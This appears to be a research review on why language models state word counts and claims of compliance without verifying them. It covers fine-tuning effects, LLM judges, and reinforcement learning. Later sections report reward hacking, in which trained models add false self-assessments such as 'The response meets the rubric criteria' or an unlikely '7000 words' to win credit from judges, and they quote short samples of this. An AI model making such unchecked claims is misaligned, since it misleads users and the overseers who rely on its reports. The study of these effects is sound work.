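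Visible numbers are awkward, so it would be useful to train a model to keep count without them. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this by combining two kinds of training.

The first is reinforcement learning with code as the grader. If a user asks for c words and the model writes L, the reward is

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

A 150-word reply to a request for 200 words therefore scores 0.75. The model writes several replies to each request, and training makes replies like those that score above the group's average more likely.

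The second is practice at counting. The researchers take a reply the model has just written, add the question "Count how many words are in the text above?" and train the model to give the true number. Even a reply that badly missed its target is useful, because code can count its words. The weight given to this practice is highest at the start of training and falls to zero by the end.

On *LIFEBench*, where 100 is a perfect score, the combination did better than reinforcement learning alone for all four models in the study:

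| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

(These scores leave out targets above 4,000 words.)

Counting practice alone barely changed the models' scores, with Qwen2.5-3B going from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. But models that practiced counting before reinforcement learning scored about four points higher on average than with reinforcement learning alone. So counting the words in a finished text and writing to a set length are separate skills, but learning the first seems to help a model learn the second.

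Zhang and colleagues also probed Qwen2.5-7B at the first and last tokens of its replies. At the first token, information about the final length appeared only from around the tenth layer. At the last token, it was already present in the second layer, which fits what Moon and colleagues found. The model seems to have both a forecast of the reply's final length and a running measure of its length so far, and LARFT made both easier to detect with probes.

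None of this shows that LARFT makes announcements more truthful, because the scores measure whether models hit the target, not whether they state their length correctly. The counting practice also differs from an ordinary conversation. In the practice questions, the model sees its reply but not the request, so it has no target to copy, whereas in a conversation it can see the requested number when it announces a count. A model could learn to count well in practice questions and still repeat the requested number to a user.

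### Tools that count

The most reliable option is to let ordinary software do the counting, as ChatGPT did with Python in RidleyRH's thread.

Software can also count while the model writes. Xiao and colleagues paused the model at the end of each sentence, counted the text so far and inserted the total before letting the model continue. The share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and the average miss fell from 61 words to 21. For short biographies, the share rose from 9% to 74%. The quality scores hardly changed.

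Many texts still missed the target even with correct counts. A model given the count after 180 of 200 words still has to end the text well in the remaining 20. When the target was in tokens, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did slightly worse on average with the inserted counts than without them. So a tool can make the reported count correct without making the text the requested length. For a 200-word target, an accurate closing line might then be "this is 187 words".

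If the model counts its words, makes one more edit and then announces the old total, the announcement is out of date. The model can also ignore a counting tool's result and announce the requested number.

### Which announcements could be reports?

The sources of information differ in how precise an announcement they could support:

| Source | Announcement it could support | How it could still be wrong |
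|---|---|---|
| Internal position signal | A rough closing count, "about 300 words" | The sentence may not use the signal |
| Length forecast before writing | A rough preface, "a summary of about 300 words" | The text may not follow the forecast |
| Draft numbered word by word in the reasoning | An exact preface or closing count for a short text | The reply may differ from the draft |
| Visible numbering in the reply | An exact closing count | The model may skip or repeat a number |
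| Counting tool | An exact count in any position, if the text is final | The model may edit the text or ignore the result |

Without a finished draft and an accurate count of it, the word "exactly" in "here are exactly 100 words" has nothing behind it.

A model needs more than a word count to verify the claim "This meets all your requirements." If the user asked for 200 words, three examples and a formal tone, the model would have to check each separately, and a word-counting tool checks only the first.

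## Does the wording come from training examples?

Fine-tuning on examples could teach a model to write "here are exactly 100 words" without teaching it to count, because the finished samples don't show whether their writers counted the words. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, reports that after a few thousand samples, a model's output has the samples' format and phrasing.

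### An announcement at the start

Take 100 invented sample replies to requests for an exact number of words. Seventy open with "Here are exactly N words:", where N is the number in the request, and the other 30 go straight into the text. Training tries to reduce the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If we treat the announcement as a single token with probability p, the average loss on the opening is

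loss = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

| Probability of the announcement (p) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p). The formula doesn't depend on whether the texts had the right number of words, so the best p is 0.7 whether all 70 announcements were true or all were false. The number N in the announcement always matches the request, so the model does best by copying it.

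If the announcement has a probability of 0.7, it will appear in about 70 of 100 replies when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely token, the announcement will appear every time, so a phrase found in most of the training examples can end up in all of the model's replies.

The model can also learn which requests to answer with a stated word count. If the people who wrote the training examples stated their counts mainly on short texts, the model would too. Since it also hits short targets more often, the replies that state a count would be the right length more often than its replies overall, even though it checked nothing.

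### A count at the end

By the time the model writes a closing count, the text is there to be counted, so accurate samples could teach a check. Whether they do depends on what the samples look like. Here are three invented replies to a request for 200 words:

| Sample text | Closing line in the sample | What predicts the closing line |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | "Word count: 200" | Copying the request or counting the text |
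| 187 words | "Word count: 187" | Counting the text |
| 187 words | "Word count: 200" | Copying the request |

Only the 187-word reply with an accurate count encourages the model to count. If every sample is like the top row, the model can do just as well by copying the number from the request, which is much easier. Removing replies that missed their target length from the training data also removes those that stated their length accurately.

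The method Zhang and colleagues used to make exact-length requests can produce a dataset with no misses. They had a model rewrite each instruction to demand the length that an existing reply already had, and kept 8,732 samples after filtering. This is a sensible way to get replies that comply, but if someone added true closing counts to such replies and fine-tuned a model on them, every count would equal the number in the request. The counting exercises Zhang and colleagues gave their models avoid this problem because the questions leave out the request.

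A dataset without misses also contains no examples of admitting one. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar gap in mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on samples that disproved false statements, then asked it to classify statements as true or false. Before fine-tuning, the model had mostly declined to judge true theorems, but afterwards it called 70% of them false. The samples had taught it to claim confidently that a statement was false and had included no case where that claim was wrong. Something like this could explain why none of the answers Yuan examined included an admission that it had fallen short.

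Training examples can teach a model to do a real check if they show the steps. In an experiment in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), a reasoning model wrote step-by-step critiques of solutions to maths problems. The researchers kept only the critiques whose verdicts on each step matched existing labels, and fine-tuned other models on about 1,000 of them. These models became much better at finding errors, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained over 70 points on F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 100. For word counts, the equivalent would be examples that number every word before stating the total. A bare "Word count: 187" gives the model only the result, so it has to find a method itself.

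But a model can also learn the layout of a calculation from calculations that are wrong. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on three-line samples such as "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26", in which all the numbers were random. They then used reinforcement learning, with correct answers as the goal, to train it on school maths problems. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right:

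| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Correct worked solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight samples with false sums | 69.3% |

The grading code accepted only one layout, and the model formatted its solutions badly without fine-tuning, which may explain part of its low score. Still, eight false sums were enough to show the model how a solution should look.

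Before reinforcement learning, it did matter whether the samples were correct. When Misra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on full worked solutions and corrupted more and more of them, its score fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. The most harmful samples had correct working followed by a wrong final answer. A false word count at the end of a text is similar, because it contradicts the text above it. So false samples can do real damage when the right answer depends on earlier text, but when the count comes first, there is no text yet to compare it with.

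### Which words fine-tuning changes

The idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches style goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), and alignment (the later training that turns it into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with users. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its replies to be at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model.

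Their samples also show how prefaces get into training data. The researchers wrote 200 of the replies themselves and often began with an acknowledgment of the question, because early experiments suggested that a consistent format helped. Another 200 samples were wikiHow articles, which typically open with "This article...". The researchers replaced this with "The following answer...", a change that didn't require anyone to check the text.

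Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a fine-tuned model write replies and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given everything before it. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here". The two models differed most at the start of replies.

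In all three pairs of models that Lin and colleagues compared, "Here" often ranked higher as a possible next word in the assistant model than in the base model. Two of the three assistant models had learned only from examples, so this change can happen without reinforcement learning. It can also happen without any further training, since a base model could write much like an assistant when given three well-styled examples in its prompt.

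This suggests how a preface could arise. Fine-tuning makes "Here" a likely first word. Once the reply begins "Here are exactly", the base model can probably supply "100 words" by itself, because the number is in the request. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, and their prompts were general questions, not requests for exact lengths.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how deep the changes from fine-tuning go. They froze all of a base model except its last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the fine-tuned model. The base and fine-tuned models had differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed almost all of that difference. A larger share of the difference remained later in the reply.

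One of their examples asks for the total price of some pastries. The base model adds up three prices without multiplying by the quantities and gets $203. With the new last layer, it opens with "To find the total cost" and sets out the right steps, but then adds $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. It repeats this wrong total in a closing sentence that begins "So, the total cost". The fully fine-tuned model gets $694, which is correct. The new last layer improved the method and produced an assured conclusion, but it didn't make the addition reliable.

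"Here are exactly 100 words:" fits within the first ten tokens, so a shallow change could well be enough to teach it. An accurate word count at the end requires information about the whole text. A new last layer could use that information if earlier layers already passed it on, but it couldn't count the words itself.

Other work points to the start of the reply. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base and fine-tuned models disagree more often where the base model is unsure what comes next. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) found that alignment training sharply narrows the range of likely continuations early in a reply.

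The pattern is different for reasoning models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models that had no reasoning training. Soon after the start of the text, the small models' first choices differed from the reasoning model's at about 20% of positions, but this rose again to about 30% later in the text. The differences were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, in words such as "Wait" and "Let me check". Size doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a small reasoning model from the same family agreed with the large one throughout. "Let me check" can therefore be a learned phrase too, and only the words after it can show whether the model checked anything.

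Reinforcement learning on maths problems seems to change fewer tokens than fine-tuning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the method of Lin and colleagues to both. After fine-tuning, 78.9% of tokens were still the base model's first choice and 5.5% fell outside its top three. Reinforcement learning changed far fewer tokens, mostly words related to calculation and reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses a different measure, the gap between the base and trained models' probabilities, and reports almost no change at over 83% of positions with one reinforcement learning method and over 98% with another. These results suggest that stylistic phrases come from training examples. But the training in *Sparse but Critical* rewarded answers that could be verified, and training with a judge that gives confident phrases higher scores might have a different effect.

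### Is fine-tuning only about style?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis at best an oversimplification. When they fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number rose into the thousands. Scores on maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions rose steadily with the number of examples.

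This is a good argument against the claim that fine-tuning teaches no skills, but it makes a learned phrase a more plausible explanation for the announcement. If fine-tuning teaches style before skill, a model could learn to say "exactly 100 words" from its first hundred examples but need thousands more to get better at writing 100 words. Its announcements would often be false in the meantime. None of these studies tracked announcements during training, so this remains a prediction.

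Raghavendra and colleagues also compared a model fine-tuned on the *LIMA* samples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 maths examples. The *LIMA* model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths model solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the *LIMA* model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. Choosing training samples by such a judge's preferences would favour a chatbot's manner over correct answers.

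Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a more precise version of the hypothesis. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

C(task at score δ, given model θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ

On this version, a pretrained model makes the program needed for many hard tasks much shorter. The program can contain a prompt, some training data or changes to the model. With only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the researchers raised OLMo3-32B's score on school maths problems from under 30% to 72.2%. On the instruction-following test that uses code to check replies, the best scores required programs of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes. These sizes are upper limits, since shorter programs might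 exist.

The definition includes a target score, so it is consistent with the finding that performance keeps improving with more examples. A short program may reach a good score, while the best possible score requires a far longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to follow Chen and colleagues in treating only changes to the last layer as superficial.

But we can't use this version of the hypothesis to determine whether a model learned a phrase or a check, because both can be short. "Here are exactly 100 words:" has 27 characters, and the Python code that counts the words in a text, `len(text.split())`, has 17. Which one the model learns depends on which one improves its performance on the training samples.

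### Phrases that pass from model to model

The best evidence that training examples cause particular wording comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a reply, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Using only the first token, accuracy was about 50%, compared with 20% for guessing. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", and Claude favored "here" and "according to". In a related test with four open models, asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

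The researchers then changed the training samples in two experiments, each with a classifier that had to tell two models apart:

| Models | Samples for fine-tuning | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two different base models | The same ChatGPT dialogues for both | 59.8%, down from 96.5% |
| Two copies of one base model | Llama's replies for one, Gemma's for the other | 98.9% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Different models sounded alike when trained on the same samples, and copies of one model became easy to tell apart when trained on different samples. Because the researchers controlled the samples, this is evidence that the samples affected the models' style. But they studied writing style in general and didn't examine claims about word counts.

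If models learn these announcements from other models' replies, an announcement that was true in the original reply could be false when another model repeats it. Suppose a large reasoning model drafts a text, numbers every word in its hidden reasoning and then writes "Here are exactly 100 words:". A developer collects the visible replies and fine-tunes a smaller model on them. This training data pairs the phrase with texts that do have 100 words, but it leaves out the numbering. The smaller model can therefore learn to write the announcement without learning to number the words.

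### Could the wording come from pretraining?

Pretraining text also contains word counts, which students put at the end of essays and writers put on manuscripts and stories. Most of these counts are presumably right, since word processors supply them.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) traced sentence patterns to pretraining in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They looked for repeated sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun. About 75% of the patterns that the model OLMo-7B overused were among the most common sequences in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences from its output. The model had learned the patterns by the first saved checkpoint, after only 4 billion tokens.

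These are patterns of grammar rather than particular phrases. "This essay has 538 words" has the same pattern as "This house has three bedrooms", so finding the pattern in pretraining data wouldn't explain why a model makes a claim about length. Finding it does suggest that fine-tuning seldom has to teach the model a new sentence form. More likely, fine-tuning teaches the model when to use one it already has.

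The number a model states should depend on whether it learned the wording in pretraining or fine-tuning. When an ordinary document ends with "Word count: 1,940", there is often no request to copy the number from, so a model can predict it only from the text. Pretraining on such documents should teach the model to estimate length roughly. Fine-tuning on samples that all meet their length targets should teach it to copy the number in the request.

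Essays written to a word limit tend to have counts near the limit that don't match it exactly. A model could learn to produce such numbers without counting, which could be how the *Twelfth Night* essay got its "538 words" when the user had asked for 500. ChatGPT's "exact word count of 1350 words" looks much more like the result of training on requests and replies.

Pretraining may supply the sentence "here are exactly 100 words" and a weak ability to estimate length, while fine-tuning makes the sentence a normal part of a reply. Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation between base models' estimates of their answers' lengths and the real lengths, which is one reason to doubt that ability. But those models were small, and estimating an answer's length is different from completing "Word count:" below a finished text.

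### An audit of the samples

None of these studies counts the compliance announcements in a fine-tuning dataset or checks whether they are true. The idea that models learn the announcements from training examples is therefore an inference from how the loss works and how other phrases spread. OLMo would be a good model for testing it because its developers have released its pretraining data, its fine-tuning data and saved versions from different stages of training.

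The first step would be to find every request for a specific length in the training examples and record whether the sample reply includes an announcement and, if so, where. Prefaces, closing counts and general assurances should be grouped separately, because the model can learn something different from each. As with the models' own replies, the audit has to include samples without an announcement.

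The audit then needs a rule for counting words. Zhan and colleagues split text at spaces, which makes "don't" one word. The code in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses a standard language-processing tool and drops punctuation marks. That tool splits "don't" into two words, "do" and "n't". Ten such contractions would add ten words to the count, enough to make a true claim of "exactly 200 words" false. Running the audit under both rules would show how many verdicts depend on the choice.

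For word counts stated at the end of a response, the audit should check whether samples that missed their target length state the real length or the requested one. If almost no samples missed, the data would do little to teach the model anything other than copying the requested number.

Even a complete audit would show only that the samples and the model have the same habit. To test for cause, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on different versions of the data:

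| Version of the data | What should happen if the samples are the cause |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The model announces about as often as the samples do |
| Announcements removed | The model rarely announces |
| Announcements added to half of the replies that lacked one | The model announces more often |
| Misses with honest closing counts added | Closing counts move towards the real length |

The researchers should measure announcements before any reinforcement learning, which could change the rate again. In one experiment with graders, claims of compliance became more common after the model had finished training on teacher-written examples, so the examples alone may not account for the final rate. If the copy trained without announcements still makes them about as often as the other copies, the wording must come mainly from pretraining.

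## Do graders reward the announcement?

A false announcement can earn credit only from a grader that misses the error. Code that counts words will always detect a false word count, but much of today's training relies on judges that read the reply instead.

### Can a judge check a count by reading?

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks which college to choose and wants the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times in the answer. Two replies ask about the user's preferences and name no college. Reply A has 16 p's and reply B has 13, and a human expert rated A better.

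Two judges compared these replies, with almost the same wording for the letter rule. Rubric-ARM, which judges by reading, wrongly chose B in all six of its comparisons, three with A shown first and three with B first. In one comparison it wrote that only B had enough p's. In another, with the order swapped, it wrote that neither did but that B came closer.

The other judge was ReVeR, which Liu and Wang built. It ran a short Python program on each reply, got 16 and 13, and preferred A all six times. ReVeR's rubrics contain hard rules, which a reply either meets or doesn't, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. It combines them like this:

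score = number of hard rules met + (average principle score) / 101

The second term is always below 1, so good style cannot make up for a broken hard rule. Reply A met three of the four hard rules and got 10 on the only principle, for a score of 3.10. Reply B met two and got 0, for a score of 2.00.

Stronger judges also get counts wrong. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), five judges rated the same text, and their stated word counts ranged from 79 to 120. Claude Opus 4.5 put it at about 120 words and called it similar in length to the reference texts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro put it at 79 and marked it down for being shorter. At least one of them was off by about 20 words or more.

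Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested judges on 444 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply met all the requirements, such as length, format, keywords and style, and the other broke at least one. When the worse reply broke three or more, GPT-4o picked the better one 85.1% of the time. When it broke only one, GPT-4o was right 54.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and o3-mini was right 64.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 51.9% alone, but a system that had it write and run checking code reached 78.0%. These models are old now, but running code probably still gives an advantage.

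A judge also has to learn to use such a tool well. On pairs of replies to prompts with checkable instructions, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model with ReVeR's instructions and access to Python chose correctly 70.7% of the time. Rubric-ARM, which only reads the replies, scored 70.8%. After Liu and Wang fine-tuned the small model on examples of rubric writing and judging, it reached 81.4%.

*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) had a model grade its own replies but gave it the character count from an outside tool, because models were inaccurate when the required count was large. The model then only had to check whether that number was in the allowed range. For small numbers of items, the paper found it more effective to let the model count.

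Other evidence suggests that judges are quite reliable. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) had two models write replies that deliberately followed or broke a requirement, then asked four judges which was which. The judges were right 91.5% to 94.9% of the time. They passed fewer than 2% of the replies that broke the requirement but failed 9% to 15% of those that followed it, so if anything they were too strict.

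However, when a model breaks a requirement deliberately, the failure is usually obvious and easier to notice than a reply of 187 words when the user wanted 200. The researchers had also removed requirements that judges often disagreed on, and three of the four judges had taken part in that filtering. The requirements were of all kinds, and the models were not told to add a false claim of compliance.

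### When would an announcement pay?

A judge that can't count won't necessarily believe an announcement. What matters for training is how much more likely the same text is to get credit when the announcement is there:

gain = P(credit | text with the announcement) − P(credit | text without it)

Take a 187-word reply to a request for exactly 200 words, with invented probabilities:

| Grader | Credit without "Word count: 200" | Credit with it | Gain |
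|---|---|---|---|
| Can't count and believes the claim | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Can't count and ignores the claim | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Counts with code | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With the first grader, replies that include the announcement will tend to score above average, so reinforcement learning will make the model include it more often, even though its texts are no closer to 200 words. The second grader gives credit almost at random, which is bad for training but doesn't favor the announcement.

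None of the studies here measures this gain by adding one sentence to an otherwise identical reply, but some come close. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, its correct answer and a reply with no content at all, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". The judges had to decide whether the reply matched the correct answer. These are the shares of empty replies that they accepted on questions from a range of subjects:

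| Judge | "Thought process:" | Average of ten empty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The model's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers like "Solution", but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. Bigger judges weren't always safer, as the two Qwen models show. Asking judges to reason step by step or taking a majority vote of several verdicts didn't reliably help either.

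This result shows that some judges give credit for an answer after seeing only the introduction to one, and "Here are exactly 100 words:" is that kind of introduction. The evidence about compliance announcements is indirect, though, because "Thought process:" doesn't claim anything. Zhao and colleagues tested only openers and punctuation. They suggest that future work look at phrases near the end of a reply, such as those implying that the model has verified its answer.

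A judge can also prefer a reply that looks finished to one that acknowledges missing information. In another example from Liu and Wang, a user asks what 120,000 will become in 30 years but gives no interest rate. One reply asks for the rate. The other assumes 3% a year and gets $336,960.71, but the correct figure at that rate is $291,271.50. Rubric-ARM preferred the second reply all six times because it gave a number, although one verdict noted that the number was wrong. This was partly because its rubric required a total.

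### Models that learned to claim compliance

*AdvancedIF* (2025) gives an early report of announcements spreading through training. The researchers used reinforcement learning and rewarded a reply only if a judge passed it on every item of a rubric. Early in their experiments, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge gave it undeserved credit. A general assurance could help a lot in that setup, because a reply that meets nine requirements out of ten gets no reward unless the judge wrongly accepts the tenth.

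The researchers don't report how often the model did this. The following year, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) listed self-praise, along with flattery and wordiness, among the ways models exploit this kind of training.

Liu and Wang provide counts. In October 2026, they reported training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on a mix of instruction-following and general chat prompts. The copies differed only in the judge and how its verdicts were turned into rewards. The judges Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM compare replies by reading them. ReVeR scores each reply separately and can run code. The second of its two versions has extra training in writing rubrics.

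They tested the models on the 541 prompts of the 2023 instruction-following test, where code checks the replies, and on Arena-Hard, where a judge model says which answers it prefers:

| Judge used in training | Replies that end with an explicit claim of compliance | Strict score | Loose score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 52.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 1 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 56.0 |
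| Rubric-ARM | 56 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 62.0 |
| ReVeR, first version | 2 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, second version | 2 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 56.0 |

After training with Rubric-ARM, the model claimed to have followed its instructions in about one reply in ten, up from almost none. On a second test, with 1,200 prompts, the number of replies with such a claim rose from 14 to 228, while the share of prompts on which the model followed the instructions correctly fell from 51.7% to 39.3%. Its preference score rose by 9.1 points, but only by 2.5 when the benchmark adjusted for style, so most of the improvement came from how the answers looked.

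The gap between the strict and loose scores helps explain why replies fail. Suppose a user asks for an answer entirely in lower case, and the model writes one but ends with the line "This response meets all requirements." The capital T breaks the rule, so the reply fails the strict test. It passes the loose test, which also checks the reply with its first or last line removed.

Before training, the loose score was 2.4 points above the strict one. After training with Rubric-ARM, the gap was 12 points, and the loose score was slightly higher than before. The model's answers had apparently not become worse at following instructions, but the text around them often broke the rules. On the second test, the trained model failed 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4%. Vasileva's notes about avoiding the letter "j" similarly broke the rule in otherwise good essays.

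Claims of compliance can't be the only cause. Twelve points is about 65 of the 541 replies, but only 56 end with an explicit claim, and some of those probably broke no rule. The model had also picked up other habits. It opened 117 replies with a heading or a bold line, compared with 17 before training, and ended 133 with some kind of summary or self-assessment, compared with 10.

Liu and Wang give these totals without printing the replies or checking which claims were false. Many may have been true of the answer itself, since about three-quarters of all replies passed the loose test. The experiment shows that training with this judge made the claims much more common. Extra credit from the judge is the obvious explanation, but they didn't test it by having Rubric-ARM score the same replies with the claims removed.

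The result for Rubric-RM is harder to explain. It also judges by reading, and it was slightly worse than Rubric-ARM at picking the reply that followed the instructions (67.0% against 70.8%). Yet the model trained with it made only one explicit claim on the first test. On the second, it made 47, up from 14 but still far fewer than 228. Perhaps Rubric-RM gives less weight to such claims, or the model wrote too few of them early on for training to reinforce them. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so their results can't separate the judge's effect from chance.

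The training method seems to matter as well. Liu and Wang also used Rubric-ARM for direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the judge picks the best and worst of eight replies from the original model, and the model learns to favor the better one. This raised the strict score from 72.1 to 73.9. The original model rarely claims compliance, so the judge would have had few claims to pick. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new replies, so a phrase that slightly raises the reward appears more often in the next round, where it can be rewarded again. This explanation is only a guess, since Liu and Wang don't report how often the Rubric-ARM model claimed compliance after DPO.

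### The answer that claimed 7,000 words

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much of a model's score depended on its claims. It compares two ways of preparing a small student model for reinforcement learning. In both, a larger teacher model sees the rubric for each question and the student doesn't.

In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In the second, on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's.

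Both students then went through reinforcement learning on science questions. Qwen3-32B judged whether each reply met each criterion in the rubric, and the score was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

After 600 steps, the researchers searched the replies for words and phrases including mentions of the rubric and statements about the reply's own correctness, structure, length or numerical requirements. They flagged 75.2% of replies from the model that started with fine-tuning and 1.7% from the one that started with OPD.

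One task was to derive the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The printed excerpt from the fine-tuned model's reply describes a derivation without giving one. It includes the sentences "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave that reply 1.000 and gave the other model's reply, which contained formulas, 0.648.

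The length claim was almost certainly false. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 7,000 words is about 9,300 tokens, but under the default settings the judge could read at most 8,192, including the question and the rubric. The task as printed doesn't mention a length, so the model doesn't seem to have copied the number from the request.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge grade the flagged replies again. This time they told it not to give credit for claims alone and to quote the text that supported each content criterion it accepted. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing from the reply, or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Replies that the search hadn't flagged kept their scores.

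| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Replies flagged | Original average score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| OPD | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

For the fine-tuned model, the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 replies. The new instructions lowered the average score to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. Since the other replies kept their scores, the flagged ones must have lost an average of 0.57 each.

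This is strong evidence that the judge had been rewarding claims, because the judge and the replies were the same both times. But the new instructions were also stricter in general, and having to quote supporting text might lower the scores of honest answers too. The tiny drop in the second row doesn't rule this out, because only 1.7% of those replies were regraded. Even if all of them had gone from full marks to zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.017.

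In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini graded every reply to a set of new science questions under similarly strict rules. The models that had started with OPD still scored 0.735 (3 billion parameters) and 0.829 (7 billion), so good answers can still score well under strict grading. However, the fine-tuned models did nearly as well, with 0.682 and 0.815. These scores don't contradict the fall to 0.404, because the judge and the questions were different and the models may have been at a different stage of training. But they do suggest that not every fine-tuned model in the study would fall that far.

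The original scores could also do little to improve the fine-tuned model. It wrote eight replies to each question, and for 41.2% of the questions all eight got the full score of 1. In those cases, the rubric score can't rank a reply with a real derivation above one that only claims to have it.

The 75.2% figure comes from a keyword search, which can't show whether a statement like "each section is clearly labeled" is true, so it isn't a rate of false announcements. The search also misses claims phrased in unexpected words. Most of the search terms concern the general quality of an answer, and only a small share concern word counts.

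### Did the teacher's answers plant the claims?

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference between their two models. The teacher had the rubric and instructions to maximize the score, so its answers may have contained claims of compliance alongside real content. The student would have learned both from the examples, and reinforcement learning would then have kept the claims because they were easier to produce than the content.

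This is a conjecture, though it fits with how fine-tuning is known to change a model's phrasing. The researchers don't report how many of the teacher's answers contained such claims. The teacher's prompt also included an instruction not to mention the rubric, points or scoring, so sentences like "The response meets the rubric criteria" should have been rare in its answers. Vaguer assurances, such as that the derivation is complete, could still have been common.

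Another of their runs offers some indirect support. This time the teacher's prompt asked for a complete answer and didn't mention maximizing a score. After reinforcement learning, the student often wrote instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs", and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. A search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the replies, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A different teacher prompt led to a different shortcut, which is what we would expect if the examples influence which shortcut a model finds. But with only one run of each kind, that could be a coincidence.

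Liu and Wang's experiment shows that a model can learn this habit without a teacher with a rubric. They applied reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary chat model, and it still began to claim compliance. The chat model had occasionally done so before this training, in 14 of 1,200 replies on the second test, and a judge that rewards a rare phrase can make it common. The chat model may have learned the phrase during earlier fine-tuning.

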